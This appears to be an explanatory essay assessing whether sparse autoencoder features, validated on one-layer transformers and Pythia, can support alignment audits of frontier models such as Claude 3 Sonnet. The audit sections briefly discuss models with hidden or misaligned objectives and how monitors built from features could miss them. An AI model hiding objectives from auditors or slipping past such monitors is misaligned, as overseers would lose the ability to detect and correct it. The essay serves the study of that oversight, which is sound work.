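# Whether sparse autoencoder features validated on small transformers can support audits of frontier models

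## What a sparse autoencoder measures and what an audit needs from it

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses the internal state of a larger one as a few active units out of a very large set. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on language models because people can often tell what a unit responds to, such as mentions of a particular bridge or mistakes in computer code. The method drew wide attention in 2023, after an experiment on a single-layer transformer (transformers are the architecture behind today's language models). Developers have since applied it to production models and use it in safety assessments. Whether the evidence from small transformers supports that use depends on what the standard measurements capture and what an auditor would need to learn from them about a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day.

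### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The length of that list is the layer's dimension. Every layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so a residual stream activation from halfway up the stack combines the contributions of all the layers below. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained the sparse autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on these activations, partly for that reason and partly because they are smaller than the activations inside each layer and take less compute to work with.

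There is no reason to expect each number in a residual stream activation to stand for one thing a person could name. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply a linear transformation to the residual stream, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with completely different numbers. The paper instead hypothesizes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.

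A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these extra directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions, which the researchers call superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, others appear to be faintly present too. If concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, they seldom occur together and interference does little harm. The team trained tiny networks to fit five artificial concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

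*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent concepts, each present with probability *p*, are encoded in a single number. The number is 1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither or both are. Reading positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second fails only when both occur, which has probability *p*². At *p* = 0.01, this readout explains about 99% of the variance of each concept. A purely linear readout, without a cut-off at zero like the one built into a sparse autoencoder, explains at most half, however rare the concepts are.

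The experimenters chose the concepts in these toy cases, but nobody has a list of the concepts in a trained language model. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of their result would generalise to real networks.

### The equations, and an example by hand

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a great many, it may be possible to work out the directions from a large sample of activations. The sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps. An encoder computes how strongly each unit is active, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

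fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the activation of the subject model, the language model under study. The index i runs from 1 to the dictionary size, usually a much larger number than the dimension of x. The encoder weights eᵢ form a list as long as x, and the dot product eᵢ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The number cᵢ works as a threshold. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so fᵢ, the strength of unit i, is either zero or positive. The decoder direction dᵢ is again a list as long as x, b is a constant offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts e, c, d and b, and leaves the subject model alone, so as to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

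L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The double bars denote the length of a vector. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖ so that training cannot reduce the penalty just by making the strengths small and the directions long. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use a variant named TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It keeps the *k* strongest units, sets the others to zero and needs no penalty.

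A unit together with its direction is a *feature*, and the whole set of features is the *dictionary*. The term "feature" is a little confusing because papers on superposition also use it for the concepts inside the subject model, and it is disputed whether the learned units match those concepts. Some researchers call the units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts.

Suppose a subject model has activations of three numbers and a dictionary has four features. To keep the arithmetic short, let each encoder list equal its decoder direction, let every threshold be −0.2, and let b be zero. For the activation x = (3, 1, 2) the encoder gives:

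| Feature | Direction | e · x + c | Strength f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −2.8 | 0 |

Two features are active, so the L0 of this token is 2; the L0 of a dictionary is the average over many tokens. The reconstruction is 2.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 1.2, 1.6). It misses x by (0.2, −0.2, 0.4), which has a squared length of 0.24. Since the squared length of x is 14, the features fail to rebuild 1.7% of it. (On real data the yardstick is the variance around the average activation.)

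Some of that error remains because the training loss also penalizes feature strengths. With λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.24 + 0.4 × 4.8 = 2.16. Activating features 1, 2 and 4 at strengths 3.375, 2.5 and 0.625 would rebuild x exactly but raise the loss to 2.6. Removing the thresholds would cut the squared error to 0.16 but raise the loss to 2.24. The penalty therefore favors understated strengths even when the right features are active. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it significantly harms the method.

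### Reading the standard measurements

The experimenter picks the dictionary size before training, so a dictionary of 16 million features is no evidence that the subject model has 16 million concepts. Many of the features may also be dead. Gao and colleagues, following Templeton and colleagues, count a feature as dead if it does not activate once in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures.

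L0 and reconstruction error mean little separately, and even together they can mislead. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token, by having a direction for every possible activation, but would explain nothing. Squared error also weights a direction by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much it affects the output. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary dictionary used 593 features for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, although disturbing that direction after the first token barely changed what the model wrote. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's later activations and output used two features for it.

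Loss recovered is meant to measure how well a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. The experimenter replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the subject model continue, and records how much worse it predicts the next token. This is compared with the damage from setting the activation to zero. If the prediction loss were 2 normally, 10 with the activation zeroed and 2.16 with the reconstruction, the dictionary would have recovered 98% of the loss. Even a poor reconstruction can score well, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so severely. The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, recovered 98.2%, yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing budget. The comparison with computing budget is much more informative for an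 auditor, who would want to know what the reconstruction lost. Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some replace the activation with its average instead of zero.

An automated interpretability score measures how well a description of a feature predicts where the feature activates. A language model writes the description from passages on which the feature activates, and a model then uses it to predict activations in other text. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" earned it a high score, although it is far too broad. They expect this kind of failure to become more severe as dictionaries grow and features get more specific. Measuring sensitivity, or how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its description, would expose the failure. However, Templeton and colleagues had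 trouble measuring sensitivity at scale because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. A high score also doesn't show whether the subject model uses the feature.

Steering tests more directly whether the model uses a feature. The experimenter sets the feature to a chosen strength during a run and watches the output. If the output changes as the label predicts, the direction can influence behaviour, but the model may not have relied on it before the intervention. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a related kind of edit in which the edited direction mixed two components. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could change the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the mixture changed the answer through a route that had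 played no part in the original computation. Steering experiments also need to leave the reconstruction error in place and add only the change in the chosen feature. Otherwise, the measured effect of the feature includes damage from the imperfect reconstruction.

The usual alternative to a feature is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of a known concept. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights. Nor does a failed linear probe show that the information is absent, as the example of two concepts sharing one number illustrates. Where the truth is known, though, probes provide a benchmark for dictionaries. In a study of a transformer trained on chess transcripts, which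 Shi and colleagues also review, linear probes scored 0.98 at classifying properties of the board, while the best dictionaries scored 0.48.

### Five requirements for an audit

An alignment audit looks for hidden or unintended objectives and behaviours in a model. Ordinary safety tests check whether a model behaves badly. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) motivates audits with the worry that a model may behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. Black-box auditing tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools, such as sparse autoencoders, read or change its activations. To be useful in an audit, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features would need to cover the relevant concepts, be faithful to the model's computation, have correct labels, outperform tools that need fewer resources, and produce results that outsiders can check.

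Coverage is the requirement that size affects most directly. Templeton and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. They estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with on the order of a billion live features. This is a problem for auditors, who may well be looking for something rare. A combination of features can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for New York State can jointly pick out New York City, but an auditor searching the labels for "New York City" would miss it. Absorption causes a similar gap. A general feature can stay inactive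 where a more specific one has taken over its role, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

Faithfulness means that the features describe the computation the subject model performs. The main obstacle is the reconstruction error, the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Shi and colleagues discuss an analysis of how a very small model, with 70 million parameters, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, but only when the analysis also included the reconstruction error, which people could not interpret. Removing that error from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

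Labels matter because auditors, human or automated, will rely on them. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) asked a language model to write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. The model was given evidence from inside a second model, including labelled features, and told to cite only what directly supported a finding. It cited 93.2% of the available feature entries. When Yoo secretly swapped in evidence from a different passage, it cited 95.9%. With the swapped evidence, 39 of the 60 reports scored well for correctness but badly for misuse of evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. Both models were small, and the reports concerned policy texts rather than a model's objectives, so the rates may not transfer. The experiment does show how easily a readable label can be mistaken for support. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label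 as weakly supported if it rests only on selected passages where the feature activates. They ask for tests on near misses, which are texts that resemble the concept but aren't instances of it.

Sparse autoencoder features are useful to an audit only if they outperform simpler tools. Templeton and colleagues compared some of their features with directions found by subtracting activations on a few negative examples from activations on a few positive ones. The team could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended. They claim only that features may have an advantage when examples are scarce. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted objective, however, an ordinary semantic search of the training data was as effective as a search through features at finding the incriminating documents, given the same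 query.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet for the models that matter most. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some plots. Gao and colleagues released their dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an old open model, but for GPT-4 they published only a tool for viewing the features. Outsiders can read this work and assess its methods, but they cannot repeat the measurements without the model.

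### Finding, detecting and explaining

How much each requirement matters depends on whether the auditor wants to find a problem nobody has described, detect a known problem when it occurs, or explain behaviour someone has already seen.

In principle, a dictionary is most useful for finding unknown problems, because training it takes no labelled examples of them. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on teaching models to report their own hidden objectives, notes that a linear probe can detect whether a model has a misaligned objective but cannot identify the objective. A search through a dictionary's features could identify it, if the dictionary covers the concept and the feature is labelled correctly. If the search finds nothing, that result is only as reliable as the dictionary's coverage. Choosing which features to inspect also takes some skill. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest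 features on a prompt often concerned syntax or punctuation, so they looked for features active on every prompt in a set and inactive on contrasting prompts.

When an audit is looking for a known problem, labelled examples usually exist or someone can make them, so a probe is the natural alternative to a sparse autoencoder. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe in such cases. They see a stronger case for a sparse autoencoder where one set of features can serve many questions. Complete coverage matters less for detecting a known problem, since one good feature may be enough, but that feature has to be sensitive. Even with an apt label, a feature that responds to only half the cases of deception is a poor monitor.

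To explain a model's behaviour, an auditor starts from a transcript. Attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to an output, narrows millions of features to a few candidates that the auditor can then test by steering. Faithfulness matters most in this work, because a feature can be active for benign reasons. Templeton and colleagues found that asking Claude 3 Sonnet about itself activated features for destructive AI. They note that the model might use such a feature while explaining that its training had made it harmless.

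## The first validation, on a one-layer transformer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer, which was small enough for them to test several of these requirements directly. They wanted to show that a sparse autoencoder can extract "monosemantic" units, which each respond to one kind of text. A transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token after the attention layer has brought in information from earlier ones. The individual units of the MLP layer, called neurons, often respond to several kinds of text. One neuron in their model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

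### The model and its dictionaries

The model had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, with a residual stream of 128 dimensions. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, which they chose over Anthropic's internal data to make the work easier to reproduce. They then trained dictionaries on 8 billion activations of the MLP neurons rather than on the residual stream. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, but most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

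Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because such a small model probably has fewer concepts to find, and partly because they could train it for a very long time, which they hoped would give cleaner representations. A feature's effect on the output is also almost linear in a one-layer model, and therefore easy to calculate. They acknowledge that this linearity makes it more likely that concepts correspond to directions, so the results may be less likely to hold in deeper models.

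The 4,096-feature dictionary recovered 79% of the loss and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%, where 0% corresponds to deleting the whole MLP layer. The team think these percentages are overestimates, because in informal experiments they could get similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer.

To compare features with neurons, one of the researchers scored a random sample of both without knowing which was which. He rated 412 ranges of activation strength across 162 features and neurons, giving each range up to 14 points for how confident, consistent and specific his interpretation was. It was important to include weak activations, because many neurons appear to respond to one thing when strongly active and to unrelated things when weakly active. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis.

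Automated scores also favored features over neurons. Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, described each feature or neuron from 49 examples and then predicted how strongly it would activate in 60 others. Its predictions were significantly better for features. It also judged which tokens each feature or neuron should make more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison with neurons is convincing, but the absolute scores are less so, because features from a copy of the model with scrambled weights had a higher median automated score for predicted activations than features from the trained model. The ratings also exclude 460 of the 4,096 features that were dead or almost never active.

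### Testing a feature for Arabic script

A good rating shows that a person or a model found a plausible description of a feature. Bricken and colleagues could also check a handful of features against independent definitions of the concepts. Their main example is a feature for Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu use.

The definition relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number. Arabic characters occupy known blocks of numbers, so a program can find them without understanding the text. For a string s, the team calculated how much more probable the string is in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole:

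score(s) = log [ P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ] = log [ P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ]

The second form follows from Bayes' rule and requires only the probability that the string is Arabic and the overall frequency of Arabic. If every character in s is Arabic, P(Arabic | s) is 1. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the ratio is about 770 and the score, its natural logarithm, is about 6.6. If s contains any other character, the team set P(Arabic | s) to 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a score of about −16. For tokens that hold only part of a character, the team counted how often the token occurred in Arabic text.

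Because every token was scored, specificity can be measured by counting. Of the tokens on which the feature was active, 81% were Arabic, about 600 times the base rate. The share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its strength was above 5. The weak activations could mean that the learned direction is slightly wrong, but they have little effect on the model's output.

Measuring sensitivity requires looking at all the Arabic text, including passages where the feature is inactive. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's strength had a correlation of 0.74 with the score. This correlation combines sensitivity and specificity, so it isn't the share of Arabic tokens that the feature caught. Other features were active on some of the tokens it missed, so anyone monitoring the main feature alone would have seen unexplained gaps. In a random sample, the main feature failed to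 activate on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic feature was active on all five. When a character took up two tokens, the main feature typically activated only on the second and another feature on the first.

The team tested the feature's effect on output in three ways:

- They multiplied its direction by the weights leading to the output, which estimates how much the feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The tokens it raised most were mainly Arabic characters and parts of them.
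- They set the feature to zero and let the model continue. Its predictions of Arabic tokens became worse, while the only predictions that improved were of punctuation that other scripts share.
- They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its maximum while the model wrote on. The text changed in line with the label.

These results are strong evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on the model's activations, so its training did not force a feature that responds to Arabic to also make the model more likely to output Arabic.

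The neuron that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so the feature did not simply duplicate a single neuron. The team also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a closely matching feature. They repeated the tests for three other concepts that a program can define by their characters: DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits).

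| Concept | Correlation with the definition | Correlation with the match in the second model | A source of disagreement with the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other features cover some Arabic tokens |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | The definition misses sequences with spaces |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another feature covers parts of characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | The definition also catches hexadecimal strings |

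Even for these concepts, a low correlation could reflect a fault in either the feature or the definition. The team read the cases where the DNA feature and its definition disagreed, and nearly always judged the feature to be right. They could do this because anyone can recognise a DNA sequence. They also say that they chose features that were easy to analyse, and that most others, such as one for text about fantasy games, would be hard to define in this way.

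### The parallel work on Pythia

At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models with six and 24 layers. The team trained its autoencoders mainly on the residual stream. A team member notes in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both groups arrived at similar techniques after an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. Their agreement is therefore a form of replication, though the idea had a common source.

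Cunningham and colleagues automatically scored the interpretability of 150 features from each method they compared, using GPT-4 to describe each feature and GPT-3.5 to predict its activations from the description. In the early layers of the residual stream, the sparse autoencoder scored far higher than single dimensions, random directions and two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). By layer 4 it was about level with ICA, and in the final layer it offered minimal improvement. The researchers suggest that later features may be harder to describe from the input because they are more complex, or because their effect on the output explains them better. The absolute scores were also modest, with the first five features in one early-layer dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect.

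Their causal test used a task with a known answer. After a text that mentions Alice and Bob going to a store, the model should complete "Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". The team ran the model on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place and recorded the feature strengths. They then ran the original sentence, moving a chosen set F of features to the recorded strengths:

x′ = x + Σⱼ∈F (f̄ⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ

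Here f̄ⱼ is the strength of feature j in the Vanessa version and fⱼ its strength in the original. This edit leaves the reconstruction error in place. An automated search over 50 examples ranked the features in the order to change them. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, changing a few features brought the model's predictions closer to those for the Vanessa version than changing the same number of PCA components did. But the sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close, even with many changes, because they reconstructed the activations less well.

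The reconstruction also made the model worse at predicting text. When the team substituted it for the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty, so this is a substantial loss for a single layer of a very small model.

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler version of the token-set test, counting which tokens activated a feature at each strength. One feature was active almost entirely on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. It did not cover every apostrophe, since other features responded to those in "I'll" and "don't". Cunningham and colleagues note that this kind of count works only for features that respond to a small set of tokens.

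### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues found the same division among features, and it increased with dictionary size. Their 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, the 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. This is called *feature splitting*, where several narrower features replace a broad one as the dictionary grows.

Two of the three base64 features were easy to tell apart because one responded mainly to letters and the other to digits. The distinction is useful to the model because its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token. A single-digit token is therefore followed by a non-digit, and the digit feature made digits less likely to come next. The third feature puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then found that it responded to base64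 strings that encode readable text. Nobody had been looking for such a feature, so it is a small example of the kind of discovery an auditor would hope for, although a person still had to investigate the feature to label it.

The team conjectures that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of that set. If so, the exact dictionary size is not very important, and an investigator can start with broad features and move to finer ones. But the splitting of broad features into finer ones need not reveal anything about the subject model. Shi and colleagues describe a case where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two features.

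More recent experiments suggest that the sparsity setting is also partly responsible for splitting. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measured how well dictionaries of different sizes recovered a feature for words beginning with "a". Recovery first fell as the dictionary grew, as expected from splitting, but rose again at still larger sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same sparsity as the largest. If this holds generally, some splitting comes from forcing too much sparsity on a dictionary, and the number of features on a topic depends partly on how the dictionary was trained.

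### Checks that depend on a small model

The token-set test works only for concepts that a program can recognise. Templeton and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, state that the technique does not generalise to more abstract features. They describe the one-layer model's features as reflecting a very shallow knowledge of the world, such as which nouns tend to follow "the" in a biology text. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they instead had a language model rate how well passages that activated a feature matched its description. These ratings can replace the specificity test but not the sensitivity test, because they leave out passages that did not activate the feature. The Unicode rule found Arabic text whether or not the feature responded, but no comparable rule exists for finding deception.

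Researchers can read a feature's effect directly from the output weights only when the model has one layer. In a deeper model, later layers can transform or cancel what a feature contributes. Bricken and colleagues discounted the unspecific weak activations on the grounds that stronger activations have larger effects, but they concede that they have no conclusive argument for this in deeper models. The causal part of the validation carries over better, because setting a feature to zero or holding it at a high value works at any depth. Training a second copy from a different random start is possible in principle for any model, but it takes little compute only for a tiny one.

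Coverage was already a problem in the one-layer model. Larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer features, even at 256 features per neuron, which the team took as a sign that they had not found all of the model's features. In a later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Templeton, Batson and Henighan report that most features in the very wide dictionaries were almost never active and had no obvious interpretation, which they call a barrier to scaling. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the core results on another one-layer model, but more than half of his features were of this kind. On one input, 95% of these rare features were active at once.

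Bricken and colleagues also expected that autoencoders for larger models would take a lot of compute to train. With 100 features per neuron, an autoencoder for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. Because many features are rare, it might also need a substantial fraction of the subject model's training data. They thought it plausible that training the autoencoder could take more compute than training the subject model.

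## Claude 3 Sonnet and a dictionary of 34 million features

Eight months after the one-layer study, many of the same researchers reported that the method also worked on a production model. Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model at the time. They studied the fine-tuned version that customers were using. They published the study in May 2024 and posted it to arXiv in May 2026. The model's size is unpublished, so outsiders cannot calculate how many features the dictionaries had per activation dimension, though they can for the one-layer model.

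### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They trained three dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Features | Share dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

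The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. An auditor who reads the features may therefore miss up to 35% of the variance. The team gives only these bounds, so readers cannot tell how much a larger dictionary reduced the error. Gao and colleagues measured how the error changes with dictionary size on GPT-4.

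The compute needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. In trial runs, the training loss fell roughly as a power law as the team used more compute, provided they balanced features and steps well. They used this trend to plan the largest run. The loss is only a proxy for interpretability, which was the team's actual goal. Dictionaries with a lower loss did tend to have more interpretable features. But when the team tried a different sparsity penalty, the standard measurements improved while the features became harder to interpret, and the team does not know why.

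The autoencoders learned from text similar to part of Claude's pretraining data, which included no images and none of the user-assistant conversations on which Anthropic fine-tunes the model. The missing conversations matter because an audit usually examines how the assistant behaves. Many features nevertheless responded sensibly to images and conversations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on a picture of the bridge. Another feature, which responded to dialogue and assistants in ordinary text, was active across a wide variety of conversations. When the team set it to minus two times its maximum strength, the model answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person. Templeton and colleagues consider these results encouraging but very preliminary. The passages they used to interpret features also came from public text collections without these conversations, so a feature's label may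 not describe what it does in the assistant's replies.

### Judging features without a definition of the concept

The language model that stood in for the Unicode rule was Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model. It scored how well a feature's description fitted the highlighted text in passages on which the feature was active:

- 0 if the description was irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1 if it was only vaguely related, or fitted a part of the passage away from the highlighted text
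- 2 if it was loosely related to the highlighted text, or fitted something close by
- 3 if it cleanly identified the highlighted text

Claude 3 Opus scored how well about 1,000 activations for each of four features matched the feature's description. The features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations matched very well, but weaker ones matched less well, as in the one-layer model. The bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. The team chose these four features because their meanings were straightforward, so the scores can't be generalized to the millions of others.

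A comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons is more representative. Claude 3 Opus described each one and then predicted its activations in unseen passages, and its predictions were significantly better for the features. The features also weren't simply copies of neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. But neurons are a weak baseline, and features from a scrambled copy of the model might score just as well, as happened in the one-layer study.

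None of these scores measures sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues checked only informally. They gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the strongest on average in each one. But a named bridge is an easy case. The more abstract the concept, the harder it is to tell whether a feature responds to everything its label covers.

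For one abstract feature, the researchers varied the input by hand. They first saw it respond to a Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not in a set of walking directions. They then found it active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, and labeled it "code error". The walking directions are the kind of near miss that Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for, and testing them ruled out the plausible label "misspelling". But the team suspects that many other features represent other kinds of error, so an auditor could not conclude that a program is correct just because this feature is inactive.

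Readers can go online to browse passages that activate the features and judge the labels for themselves, but they need access to the model's activations to run new tests like the one with "rihgt".

### Steering, ablation and attribution

In steering experiments, setting the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed strength made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting the code-error feature to three times its maximum made the model respond to correct code with an invented error message. At minus five times the maximum, the model reported the output a faulty program would have produced without the bug.

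The team also found a feature for addition. It was active on the names of functions that add numbers, even those that add only by calling another function, and inactive on functions that multiply. With this feature set to five times its maximum activation, the model gave 3 as the result of a function multiplying 1 by 2. This wrong answer is convincing evidence for the label because it is the sum of 1 and 2.

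The steering experiments do not quite support Anthropic's conclusion, in a summary for general readers, that the features are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world. To get interesting results, the team usually had to set features to values outside the range they had observed, and at around 100 times the observed maximum, the output typically became nonsense. They suspect they needed such values because they changed one feature at a time, while in normal use several related features would be active together. Results obtained this way leave open how much a feature contributes at the strengths it normally reaches.

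Ablation tests a feature at its natural strength. The experimenter sets the feature to zero at one token and measures how the model's prediction changes. This takes a separate run for every active feature at every token, so even a prompt of 20 tokens could require several thousand runs. Attribution estimates all these effects from a gradient:

aᵢ = fᵢ (g · dᵢ)

As before, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The experimenter picks two possible next tokens, and g gives the rate at which the difference between their scores changes with each number in the activation. In the earlier example of a small dictionary, features 1 and 2 had strengths of 2.8 and 2.0. If g were (0.5, 0, −1), feature 1's attribution would be 2.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 and feature 2's would be 2.0 × (−0.8) = −1.6, so feature 1 would favour the first token and feature 2 the second. The estimate assumes that a feature's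 effect stays proportional to its strength all the way down to zero, which was almost true in the one-layer model but may not be true in a deep one.

In the main example, the model had to work through several steps to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The team compared the correct answer, Sacramento, with the most likely wrong one, Albany. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible intermediate steps. An auditor who looked only at the most strongly active features would probably have missed several of these, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation strength, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd.

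When the researchers asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still had large effects, while those for California and Los Angeles had little. This is good evidence that the method identifies what the model used for a particular answer, not just what is related to the subject. Across this type of question and a simpler one about a man's feelings, a feature's ablation effect had a correlation of 0.81 with its attribution and only 0.12 with its activation strength. This gave Templeton and colleagues reason to select features by attribution and check them by ablation.

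"Scaling Monosemanticity" calls the basketball question a somewhat cherry-picked example. When the comparison used a different wrong answer, the method sometimes picked out features related to trivia questions in general. On some other prompts, it found only features for the input or the output. The team suspects that in those cases most of the relevant computation happened before or after the layer they studied.

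A dictionary at every layer would help with this, but it would not solve a deeper problem the team calls *cross-layer superposition*. They believe large models often spread a single concept over several layers. If layers 10, 11 and 12 each contribute part of a concept, a dictionary trained on the output of layer 11 alone would contain only a fragment of it. The residual stream after layer 12 contains the sum of all three parts, which is one reason the team worked with it. But if layer 30 contributes another part, no dictionary trained at layer 20 can represent the concept properly. The researchers consider this a fundamental problem and do not know how to solve it.

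### Coverage and the frequency of concepts

Larger dictionaries split concepts that smaller ones already covered and added concepts that smaller ones lacked. A single San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary became two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of nearby features about earthquakes, while the team found nothing related in that part of the smallest dictionary. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) reports that Leask and colleagues later found the same mix of narrower and new features.

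Only the additions improve coverage. Splitting gives an auditor more detail but makes searches harder, because someone monitoring one of the eleven San Francisco features would miss text that activates only the others. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that a sufficiently large dictionary should contain the general feature as well as the specific ones, which would remove this difficulty. But the same paper notes that the true number of features in a language model is unknown and probably very large, so we can't tell whether 34 million is close to enough.

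To measure coverage, the team checked whether each concept in several families of related concepts had its own feature. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but "especially" Feynman would just pass.

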